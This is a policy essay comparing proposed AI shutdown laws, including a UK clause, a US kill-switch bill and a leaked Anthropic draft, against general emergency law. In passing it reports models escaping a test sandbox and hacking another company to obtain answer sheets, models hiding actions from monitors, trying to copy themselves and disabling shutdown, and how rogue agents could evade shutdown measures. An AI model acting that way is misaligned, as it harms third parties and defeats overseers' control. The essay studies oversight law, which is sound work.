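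The American bill is written for an AI product that misbehaves. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security may give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The order goes to the company, which must already have built in a means of shutdown, so the drafters pictured a large, identifiable company that still controls its system.

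The bill also seems designed for a slow crisis. It gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary could act sooner on intelligence or a news report, but the company's warning might come two weeks late. The British cyber bill requires a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, as the Labour MP Luke Myer reminded the Commons in June.

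That bill also contains the government's answer to NC12. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the Secretary of State would already be able to direct a regulated organisation when a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, creates a national security risk (Hansard, 2026). The direction could require the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. This power could be used earlier than the one in the clause he was rejecting, because a threat is enough. But it applies only to organisations that the bill regulates, and it was unclear whether those included the companies that make the models. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment in the Lords to find out whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" covers large language models and chatbots.

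| Text | What has gone wrong | Who can receive the order | When the power arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | AI in a data centre has helped to compromise a network | Mainly the data centre operator | Once there is a compromise |
| Lord Clement-Jones's version | The same, with unreleased models included | Data centre operators and large AI providers | Once there is a compromise |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A large company's model has misbehaved outside testing | That company | After an incident |
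| General directions in the UK cyber bill | A regulated organisation's systems face a compromise that threatens national security | That organisation | When there is a threat |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Almost anything that threatens serious damage of a listed kind | Anyone in the area the regulations cover | When the emergency is about to happen |

### When the switch is out of reach

Two American studies from the autumn of 2026 examine what happens when the expected person cannot stop the system. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) wrote *AI Kill Switches* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They point out that engineers can build a kill switch at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data centre or its connection to the outside network, and that someone other than the developer may control it. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model,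 the company can block the account or the internet address. But if an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) has escaped without its operator noticing, different organisations may need to take several broader measures to stop it.

An official therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Legislators who write a statute that names one kind of recipient for orders settle some of those questions years in advance.

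*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, ranks the possible responses from least to most drastic.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
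| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Close the data centre | Operator of the site | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the site running |

The AI Kill Switch Act relies mainly on the developer shutting down its own model, while NC12 relies mainly on closing the data centre. Each would work in some cases where the other would fail. If a company runs a model in fifty data centres, its engineers can stop every copy from one office, but a minister using NC12 would have to work out which British sites to close. If a thief runs a stolen copy in a single rented data hall in Slough, the developer can do nothing, but a minister could use NC12 to close the hall knowing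 only its address.

Downloaded weights are the hardest case for the American bill. A company large enough to fall under the bill would have to keep the ability to shut down its technology. But once it has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the company cannot shut that copy down. A shutdown order would stop the company's own hosted service but leave the downloaded copies running.

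Closing buildings won't solve this either if there are too many of them. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so, as Colgan and colleagues note, the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have produced it. They add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

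Backup power is a more ordinary problem, and the evidence on it favours a dedicated law. Data centres have their own generators, which kept some of them running when they lost grid power in two recent events. A government that relied on the electricity company might cut power to the surrounding streets while the model kept running. NC12 would require the operator to install shutdown equipment, and sensible regulations would make it cover the generators. Colgan and colleagues also found that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic option is to go to court. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. NC12's compulsory exercises and secure line to the minister are at least an attempt to deal with this.

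In their main example, the American bill would probably not cover anyone able to stop the AI agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, retrains it for commercial hacking work, and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer is probably big enough to receive an order under the Kill Switch Act but could not carry it out, because it controls neither the retrained agent nor the machines. The firm or its landlord could shut the agent down, but a mid-sized firm is unlikely to have earned $500 million from the technology, and a landlord that only rents out space does not operate the model or offer it to anyone.

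None of this shows that a general law could switch off something that a dedicated law could not. No law can recall a model once it has been published. The problem specific to the Kill Switch Act is that it allows orders to only a short list of recipients. A committee could fix that by allowing orders to whoever controls the model, the hardware or the connection.

### The American bill's first test

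In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a real case of AI models escaping a testing environment, and lawmakers introduced the bill later the same week. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of their hacking ability, and according to Semafor they broke in to get the answer sheets.

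*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to problems caused by the Hugging Face break-in and by two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had restricted in June because of their hacking ability. But the draft on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced and about a week before OpenAI's disclosure became news. The bill is therefore a useful test of foresight, because its drafters had written down the crisis they expected before a real one happened.

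The bill's definition of a covered incident does not fit the Hugging Face break-in well. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a structured test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was part of a test that went wrong. The government's lawyers could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which by then no longer existed. The government's argument seems better as a matter of common sense. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it, so a company could say that its test was structured even though its sandbox failed.

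Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show that the break-in matched an item on the bill's list of incidents. The break-in probably fell far short of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Loss of control requires a goal that the developer did not intend, and OpenAI had presumably intended its models to score well on the test, though it did not intend the method they used. Some of the bill's examples help the government, such as a system altering safety restrictions without authorisation, so a court might well accept that this was a covered incident. But a law about rogue AI should cover a model that escaped and hacked another company without requiring this much argument.

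The June case fits even less well, because a model that has dangerous skills but has not yet misbehaved is not a covered incident. The Secretary therefore could not have used this power to restrict Anthropic's models on the grounds that they were too good at hacking.

Excluding tests makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and if each success counted as an incident, companies would test less or record less. But much of the evidence that models resist shutdown comes from tests, and developers often test a new system before they understand what it can do. A better exclusion would stop applying once the model acts outside the controlled environment, for example by affecting a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. This would take only a one-line amendment, which helps the bill's defenders. But nobody could have known the amendment was needed from the sponsors' own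 picture of the danger, which was a "deployed" model going rogue.

### What pandemic planning shows

British pandemic planning is a well-documented case of a government preparing for the wrong crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government still relied on a 2011 strategy for influenza, which focused more on coping with illness and death than on preventing the virus from spreading, and officials had not planned for a compulsory national lockdown. The 2017 National Risk Register estimated that a flu pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people and an outbreak of a new infectious disease up to 100.

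The statutes offer better evidence for drafting laws in advance. After Exercise Cygnus, an October 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill to keep in reserve. In March 2020 the government turned it into the Coronavirus Act, which went from introduction to Royal Assent in six days. Among other things, the Act let regulators register extra health workers quickly, relaxed the rules for certifying deaths, and changed sick pay. These provisions were useful because a hospital short of nurses needs more of them whichever virus is spreading.

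The drafters' work suited the actual crisis less well where it relied on assumptions about how the government would control the disease. The Act let officials send "potentially infectious" people for testing and isolation, but the government ended up confining everybody, infected or not. Some police officers then used the Act against people just for being outdoors. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong.

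On 26 March 2020 the Health Secretary used an older law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, to order people in England to stay at home. Parliament had rewritten the relevant part in 2008, after the SARS outbreak, so that it covered any infection or contamination that could seriously harm health, instead of a list of named diseases. That wording was broad enough to cover a new virus, but opponents argued in court that it did not authorise a lockdown of the whole population. The Court of Appeal rejected their case in December, more than eight months after the first order.

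The government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under that Act. Some constitutional lawyers disagreed, and the Act's demanding timetable of parliamentary votes may have influenced his explanation. But if he was right, the general law is also designed for sudden crises. The government's own lawyers might raise the same objection to using it for an AI danger that grows over several months, with public warnings throughout.

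Critics of dedicated laws can fairly cite the Inquiry, but it mostly criticised plans, equipment and official thinking. The legal record suggests that starting with a statute written for the wrong virus was better than starting with nothing. Laws drafted for one AI emergency may not adapt as easily to another. Influenza and Covid-19 are both respiratory infections that fill the same hospital wards. A hacking agent, a model that helps somebody make a weapon, and a system that deceives its developer have much less in common, and a clause written for the first may be of no use against the others.

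The most heavily used law in 2020 was specific to public health but not to one disease. A similar AI law would cover AI specifically and give powers suited to it, but leave open how the harm comes about. Neither proposal does this, because NC12 requires a compromised network and the Kill Switch Act requires a listed incident.

### The old crises in general law

Defenders of dedicated laws reply that general emergency laws are also shaped by the last crisis. Britain's first permanent peacetime law of this kind, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, passed during a miners' strike. It let the government proclaim an emergency only if "persons or [a] body of persons" had taken or threatened action that would deprive the community of the essentials of life by interfering with food, water, fuel, light or transport. This covered strikes but not floods, which nobody causes by taking or threatening action.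 Parliament did not change the wording to cover "events" until 1964, 44 years later.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 replaced earlier emergency legislation. The government had reviewed its emergency planning after protesters blockaded fuel depots in September 2000, severe floods followed that autumn, and foot-and-mouth disease led to the slaughter of millions of animals in 2001. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the review a further purpose. The Act clearly fits these events, though not every phrase can be traced to one of them. Its definition of environmental damage includes the destruction of animal life, and emergency regulations must provide for a coordinator for each affected English region. Regional coordinators make sense for a flood, but much less for an AI model running on rented computers in several countries.

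For AI, the most serious limit is that the security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism. Suppose a developer loses control of an AI system, which then copies the intelligence services' files without interrupting any public service. This is not war, and it is not obviously terrorism, which in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological purpose. Unless ministers could show a threat to life or to one of the listed services, Part 2 might not apply. A minister can add a service to the 2004 list by order, with the approval of both Houses, but cannot use that power to add a new kind of security threat. NC12 would do better here, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes serious damage to the country's security or intelligence capabilities.

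The cyber bill has a similar history. Narayan described its approach as "technology and incident-agnostic" when answering separate amendments on foreign-made communications components, but its powers are tied to a list of sectors. Melanie Ward, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, told the Commons that the existing rules cover only the sectors that officials considered critical in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The bill adds data centres, but the minister refused to add food supply or retail, arguing that these have many alternative suppliers. Other MPs pointed out that the bill would not have covered Marks & Spencer or Jaguar Land Rover, which cyber-attacks had badly disrupted in 2025. If a dangerous model were running inside a supermarket chain, the minister could have it isolated only if the chain fell within some other category.

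General law therefore has only a partial advantage here. The 2004 Act makes fewer assumptions than NC12 or the Kill Switch Act, and its assumptions are less likely to matter. But they are harder to notice, because nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

### What a definition by consequences leaves undecided

The usual remedy is to define an emergency by its consequences, as the 2004 Act mostly does. This helps settle when the powers can be used, but somebody must still work out during the crisis what the minister should order, and whom to order. Whether that delay is tolerable depends on what is missing. The government can act without legal certainty and argue about it later, as it did in 2020, when the lockdown stayed in force while the courts considered it. But broad legal wording can't supply a missing switch, telephone number or trained engineer during the crisis. The 2004 Act has a separate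 part on advance planning, but it is for bodies such as councils, emergency services and utilities, not AI companies.

Equipment built for the wrong crisis can still be worth having. A shutdown switch installed with a cyber-attack in mind would also stop a model that was helping someone make a weapon, provided that the law let the minister use it. The same is true of the Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies be able to suspend accounts and stop a model running. In both proposals the preparations are more adaptable than the powers, because the narrow assumptions are in the triggers and the lists of recipients. Legislators can easily reword those before the law passes.

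NC12 requires regular exercises to check that an operator can receive and carry out a shutdown order, which rehearses the case where everything works. Regulations could make the preparations even more adaptable by requiring a different scenario each time, including one in which the operator does not answer and one in which copies of the AI system are already running elsewhere. The Covid-19 Inquiry similarly recommended that the government plan for a range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case.

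A wider trigger that let the minister act on any serious danger from AI, whatever its cause, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the stolen files and the chatbot teaching people to make a pathogen. But it would also have removed the compromised network from NC12, which is one of the few facts a minister must establish before closing a data centre. The only substantial limit left would be how serious and how likely the harm has to be.

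## Checking whether the bar for use is lower

The wider a law's trigger is, the more important its thresholds for how serious and how likely the harm must be. Critics of dedicated laws expect those thresholds to be low. A general emergency law lets a government override almost any statute, so legislators are careful to restrict its use. A power that only switches off computers looks much less alarming, so they may accept a looser test for it.

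Whether a dedicated AI emergency law sets a lower bar for use depends on what the government would otherwise use. For a British draft, that is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. The United States has no close equivalent, and its government published no standard for the order it gave in June 2026, but Part 2 is still a useful comparison for the American texts.

### The triggers side by side

The comparison has to use the exact wording of each text, because a risk described as "catastrophic" in a press release may have a milder definition in the text itself. A missing test matters as much as a strict one, because officials can use the powers without meeting it.

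The wording for Part 2 comes from sections 19 to 27 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the threshold that Politico found in the leaked text of Anthropic's draft, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) quotes the draft's provisions on the court.

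| Test | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | NC12 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | An event or situation "threatens serious damage" | A network compromise involving AI "poses a catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident has occurred" | A model poses a risk through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control |
| How firmly | Whoever makes the regulations is "satisfied" | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | The Secretary "determines" | A court decides "without deference" to the government |
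| How serious | Serious damage | Large-scale disruption of essential services, significant loss of security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to life | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident, no minimum for the other three | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How likely | "May cause" | "Reasonable likelihood" | No test of future harm | "Foreseeable" |
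| How close | Has occurred, is occurring or "is about to occur", with an urgent need to act | None | None, though the order must fit the incident's "immediacy" | "Imminent" |
| Must other law be insufficient? | Yes, but it is enough that it "might be" | No | No | No such test reported |
| Proportionality | "In due proportion" to the emergency | None in the clause | "Proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident | The court considers the harm the order would do |
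| Who decides | The King in Council or a senior minister | The Secretary of State | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who reviews, and when | Both Houses vote within seven days of laying | Parliament receives a report within seven days | The Secretary reconsiders within five days of a petition, and an appeals court can review | The court, before the order |

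The general law sets almost no minimum probability of damage, because an event threatens human welfare if it "may cause" one of the listed kinds. The emergency must be about to occur, but an emergency is only a threat of damage. A minister could therefore make regulations the day before a company released a dangerous model, even if the damage was months away.

The test about other laws is also easier to meet than it looks. It is met if finding out whether an existing power applies would risk serious delay, and the words "in particular" before the listed grounds allow other grounds.

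Part 2 sets a strict test for the need to act. Besides necessity, urgency and proportion, the minister must declare that each provision is appropriate and that the regulations respect human rights. If MPs are on a long break, the Speaker must bring them back within five days.

### What the AI texts leave out

NC12 has most of the first group of tests but almost none of the second. Its orders are called "last-resort powers", but UK Parliament's text does not require the minister to try or even consider anything else first. The harm need not be imminent, and the shutdown need not be necessary or likely to help. The Human Rights Act would still require the minister to weigh the operator's property rights, and a court could quash an irrational order, but those limits apply to nearly every ministerial decision.

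NC12 seems stricter than Part 2 on seriousness, but the gap is narrower than a reader might expect from the word "catastrophic". "Severe, large-scale harm to human life" is certainly a higher bar than "serious damage", but the minister needs only one of the three listed harms. Another of them, large-scale disruption to essential services, could mean a day on which nobody can pay by card, which would also be serious damage under the 2004 Act.

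The clause contains a second, lower bar. The regulations may allow the Secretary of State, or anyone the Secretary of State designates, to close premises and turn off systems on a reasonable belief that an offence against the operators' standing duties "may be about to be committed". Read literally, this would let an official close a data centre because its owner seemed likely to skip a drill. The list of permitted steps ends with any "other action necessary to control the risk" from an AI emergency, and the word "other" suggests that the closures must serve the same purpose. A court might therefore read the power more narrowly, but the drafter should settle this in the clause itself.

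NC12 therefore lowers the bar, mainly by leaving out tests. The regulations that create the power could supply them, but ministers would write those regulations, and the clause does not require the regulations to be strict. A committee could instead add the tests to the clause by copying the words "necessary and proportionate" from the government's own vendor-related directions in the same bill, and adding that the need must be urgent.

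The AI Kill Switch Act, now H.R. 9917, is harder to classify. Its bar is higher than Part 2's in one respect, because the Secretary can act only after an incident has happened, not on a forecast. But the threshold that most press reports quote, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, applies to only one of four kinds of incident. The other three, which include concealment from a monitoring mechanism, require no harm. For sabotage of a shutdown instruction, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not require the system to be responsible, so an engineer who stalled the instruction could cause a qualifying incident.

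The concealment test might be very easy to meet. If a large company's agents carried out 50 million tasks a day, and a model hid something from its monitor, such as a failed software test, in one task in ten million, five covered incidents would occur each day. The Secretary could then make the necessary determination on any day, and the only real limit left would be that the order must be proportionate.

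That limit is useful but incomplete. The bill ties proportion to the incident's nature and immediacy. It tells the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what shutdown capability companies must maintain, but it doesn't repeat that instruction for when the Secretary gives an order. The bill therefore sets a lower bar for seriousness than Part 2 does for three of its four incidents. Still, a genuine loss of control is far more worrying than a hidden test result, and the drafters had good reason to cover it before anybody dies.

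Anthropic's draft raises the bar in almost every row. Anthropic's June framework, published four months before the leak, defined a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". Under the draft, a model can be blocked only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent. A risk is material if it is large enough to matter and imminent if it is about to cause harm. A model that would help a terrorist group build a weapon over the next nine months poses a material risk that may not be imminent until the ninth month.

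If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, waiting until harm is imminent could mean acting too late, because the last chance to prevent the harm comes before the release. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act has a better test, which covers a danger that could kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An AI bill could likewise define "imminent" by the time left to prevent the harm.

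Two proposals from November 2026 are too vague to include in the table. Three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and California's recommendations would allow an immediate shutdown in an "emergency". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that neither proposal specifies what evidence would be enough. The federal phrase at least addresses seriousness and timing, which "emergency" doesn't do without a definition.

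### How probability words stack

A trigger can contain several expressions of doubt, which together may set a lower bar than any one of them suggests. NC12 requires "reasonable grounds to believe" that there is a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk with a "reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to" one of the listed harms. British law attaches no percentage to either phrase.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a minister has reasonable grounds once there is a 0.5 chance that a compromise is as dangerous as officials fear, and that a likelihood becomes reasonable at 0.3. Suppose also that the compromise will do no harm if the officials are wrong. The chance of harm at which the power becomes available is then

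0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15%.

A strict reading of the phrases, as 0.7 and 0.5, would give a bar of 35%, while a loose reading, as 0.4 and 0.1, would give 4%. The same wording could therefore support bars that differ almost ninefold.

A judge would consider separately whether the minister's evidence satisfied each phrase, rather than multiply such values. An order can therefore pass every test and still rest on a chance of harm that Parliament would have rejected if it had seen the number.

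The phrase "contributing to" weakens the trigger in a different way. Under NC12, AI need only have contributed to the compromise, and the resulting risk need only contribute to the harm. If criminals use a chatbot to polish the email that gets them into a hospital network, AI has contributed to the compromise, and the compromise may well contribute to deaths. Closing the data centre that runs the chatbot would not help the hospital, since the criminals are already in its network. If a shutdown would prevent the harm in only one case out of three, a 15% chance of harm means a 5% chance that the order prevents it.

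Part 2 also adds one uncertainty to another. A minister must be satisfied that an emergency is about to occur, which may mean only that a situation which "may cause" damage is about to arise. But the regulations must also be necessary for preventing, controlling or mitigating some aspect of the emergency, which rules out an order that would achieve nothing. NC12 could get most of the same benefit from one added condition, that the minister reasonably believes the shutdown would prevent or reduce the harm.

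### When a lower bar is right

Defenders can accept that a dedicated law has a lower bar and reply that it should. Let C be the cost of an order, L the loss that it would prevent, and p the chance that the loss would otherwise happen. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > C, which means p > C/L.

If a shutdown costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £100 billion, the minister should act once the chance of that loss exceeds 1%. On those figures, the illustrative 15% threshold in NC12 is much too high, because it would stop the minister from acting when the chance is between 1% and 15%.

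The reply also exposes a fault in the American bill's best-known figures. Ten deaths and $100 million measure damage that has already happened, which no order can reverse, whereas L is the damage still to come. A model that caused a fatal accident would meet the test even if the accident could not recur and a shutdown would save nobody. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, warns that waiting for deaths turns the switch into a tool for clearing up after disasters, while acting on every anomaly could cut off important services by mistake. The bill's provision for three harmless incidents avoids the wait for deaths but creates the risk of mistaken shutdowns.

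The formula assumes that the shutdown order would prevent the whole loss. If copies of the model are running elsewhere and a shutdown would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the bar in the example rises from 1% to 10%. If a shutdown would prevent none of the loss, the order is not worth giving at any probability.

A bigger weakness is that L has no upper limit. A minister who fears a £10 trillion disaster needs only a 0.01% chance of it to justify a £1 billion order, and hardly anyone could prove that a new and powerful model was safer than that. The calculation is a sensible guide for an honest official with a reasonable estimate of the loss, but it would be useless as a legal limit because anyone who wanted to use the power could always imagine a larger catastrophe. This is a good reason for a statute to set a minimum probability, even though the arithmetic would sometimes favour acting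 below it.

### What false alarms do to the calculation

Critics respond by pointing to the risk of false alarms. Suppose officials receive 100 alerts about dangerous AI systems, of which one is real. They use a test that catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, and they issue an order for each system it flags. On average, they will issue 0.9 orders against the dangerous system and about 5 (5% of 99) against harmless ones. About 85% of their orders will be mistakes, even though the test sounds accurate.

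This rate of false alarms does not refute the defenders' calculation. At £1 billion each, the 5.85 orders cost £5.85 billion and prevent £90 billion in losses on average. If those figures are right, a minister should keep issuing orders even when five out of six are mistaken. The false-alarm argument succeeds only if real emergencies are much rarer or the losses are much smaller. The table uses the same test but varies how many alerts are real.

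| Share of alerts that are real | Share of orders that are correct | How many times the cost the loss must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 57 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 557 |

If the loss is a hundred times the cost, acting on the test is worthwhile in the first three rows but not in the last. Nobody has measured these rates for alerts about AI. How often governments use other emergency powers is some guide to their behaviour, but little guide to how many AI alerts will be real.

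Defenders must therefore assume that at least a small share of alerts are real emergencies, that the losses from a real emergency are many times those from an order, and that a mistaken order does limited damage, which ends with the order. The last assumption is doubtful for NC12. Its compulsory post-mortem includes measures to prevent a recurrence and makes no exception for mistaken orders, so an operator whose systems were never dangerous would apparently still have to take those measures.

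Critics also need assumptions. They can argue that the harm from false alarms grows faster than their number, because hospitals and banks will stop relying on a model that may be shut down without warning, and operators will take each order less seriously than the last. They can also argue that a low bar makes the evidence less reliable. The American bill relies partly on companies to report their own incidents, and a company that fears losing its main product over a report has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. A test that catches 90% of emergencies when companies are candid might catch 60% when they are not. I find this second argument more persuasive, although it also supports heavy penalties for failing to report.

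### Court approval

Anthropic's draft deals with false alarms by having a judge decide before the order takes effect. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to block dangerous deployments, under rules designed to prevent government overreach. In the leaked version of the draft, the Commerce Department would petition a federal court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, DC, would make the decision.

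Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The labs could pay these evaluators as long as their pay did not depend on the results. After receiving a report, the department would have to prepare its own case, so several days could pass between the discovery of a danger and a hearing.

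Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the design after the leak. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he compared the design to the way American courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and added that the government would keep its export controls and national security authorities.

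The workplace comparison supports Cimino's point about speed. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order of up to five days without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz replies that this means shutting something down first and arguing later, which is what he wants for AI. He also objects that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent.

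Hashim reports a narrower complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public (C above), but not the expected harm of leaving the model running (p × L). The judge must already have found an imminent risk above the threshold, so the draft doesn't ignore that harm entirely. But a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 60 million both meet the threshold, and the instruction gives the judge no reason to treat them differently. The Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault, since it ties the order to the incident and leaves out the harm to people who depend on the model.

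A court's review could reduce both false orders and total cost. Suppose that, for the same 100 alerts, officials impose a three-day hold on every system they flag, and a judge then extends only some of the holds to 30 days. A 30-day order costs £1 billion, spread evenly over the days. If the judge is as accurate as the officials and makes independent mistakes, he or she will extend an average of 0.81 correct orders and about 0.25 false ones. The share of correct orders rises from 15% without the judge to 77% among those extended, and the total cost falls from £5.85 billion to about £1.5 billion.

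But the judge also lets through a tenth of the real emergencies the officials had caught. If an emergency would cause a £100 billion loss, these mistakes cost £9 billion on average, more than the £4.3 billion the check saves. If the loss would be £10 billion, they cost only £0.9 billion, so the check is well worth having. The cost equals the saving at a loss of about £48 billion. Mowshowitz and Cimino may therefore disagree less about courts than about the size of the disaster they have in mind.

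This estimate depends more on independence than on legal skill. A judge who sees only the officials' evidence will tend to repeat their mistakes, so a technical adviser or the developer's logs might improve the decision more than a longer hearing would.

Courts also guard against officials who act in bad faith. A Secretary could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated concession from a company, and might never need to give the order. Review after the event does little to prevent this, because if no order is given, there is nothing to review. Requiring a court's approval beforehand does more, since a company can ignore a threat that the Secretary couldn't get a court to approve. Mowshowitz acknowledges the danger of such threats, which is the best argument for Anthropic's design. The strongest objection to the design is the delay, particularly as Colgan and colleagues already expect American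 authorities to depend on the courts when firms refuse to act.

A drafter can keep most of the protection without the delay by letting the official act at once and making the order lapse unless a judge approves it within a few days. This would put the burden of seeking approval on the government, as Part 2 does by requiring a vote. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the order continues if the company does nothing. To contest it, the company must petition the Secretary within 48 hours. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to take the order to a federal appeals court.

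### Graded orders and short duration

Graded orders make a lower bar easier to defend because the milder ones reduce C, the cost of acting. If slowing a model down costs £50 million and would prevent a fifth of a £100 billion loss, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 0.25%. A full shutdown costing £1 billion breaks even at 1%, even if it would prevent the whole loss. A statute could reflect this by requiring only a credible risk for the mildest measures and much stronger evidence for a shutdown.

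The Kill Switch Act comes close. It lists throttling, disabling a single capability and moving users to an earlier version of the model as measures that the Secretary should consider when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and it mentions a "credible risk" there. But the same trigger applies to every order, from suspending a single account to a total shutdown. The requirement that orders be proportionate would discourage the Secretary from closing a whole service over a minor concealment, but would still allow some kind of order almost every day. Grading makes up for part of the lower bar in this bill, and requiring a minimum level of harm or danger for full shutdowns would make up for much of the rest.

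NC12 gives the minister fewer options. They can shut down a whole data centre or only particular AI systems in it, which helps when a hospital's records are in the same building, but the clause provides no milder order for cases where the evidence is weak.

Keeping an order short also reduces its cost, and it gives officials time to find out whether they were right. In the example above, a three-day order costs £100 million instead of £1 billion, so it is worth making at a tenth of the probability, provided three days is long enough to remove the danger or justify an extension. Part 2's loose wording on likelihood is acceptable largely because its regulations lapse so quickly. Neither NC12 nor the Kill Switch Act sets an end date for a shutdown, so a minister who acted on weak evidence could leave the order in place without ever having to produce more.

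## Estimating whether the power would become routine

Critics predict that an AI emergency power would become an ordinary tool of government. The wording of a law limits what officials may do, but their incentives and habits determine how often they do it. A minister who could close a data centre on weak evidence, with no end date on the order, might still almost never do so. Nobody can test the critics' prediction directly, but governments have held emergency powers over terrorism, strikes, sanctions and failing financial firms for decades, and have used some of them constantly and others never.

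Using a power becomes routine when its holder stops looking for a new reason each time. That can happen through many separate orders or a single order that nobody ends, so a small number of orders isn't always a sign of restraint.

### How an exceptional power becomes ordinary

Declaring a national emergency makes headlines and leads people to ask who let things get so bad. An order requiring one company to slow down one model might go unnoticed, so a minister would need less of a reason to give it. This is a drawback of graded orders, because the mild measures that a statute might allow on weaker evidence are also the ones most likely to become routine.

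An expiry date helps only if someone reconsiders the case when the order is due to expire. If the official who made the order also renews it, then after several renewals it is easiest to copy the previous one.

Officials also have to think about blame. Let B be the blame for a disaster that an official could have prevented, b the blame for an order that turns out to be unnecessary, and p the chance of the disaster. If the order would work, holding back brings expected blame of p × B, and acting brings (1 − p) × b. An official who cares only about blame therefore acts when

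p > b / (b + B).

If an unprevented disaster would bring 99 times as much blame as a needless order, an official trying to avoid blame would act once the chance of disaster reached 1%. If it would bring only four times as much, the official would wait until the chance reached 20%. Closing a data centre that a hospital depends on would harm identifiable people, so doing it needlessly would bring more blame. Fear of blame should therefore push ministers towards small, quiet orders more than towards closing whole sites.

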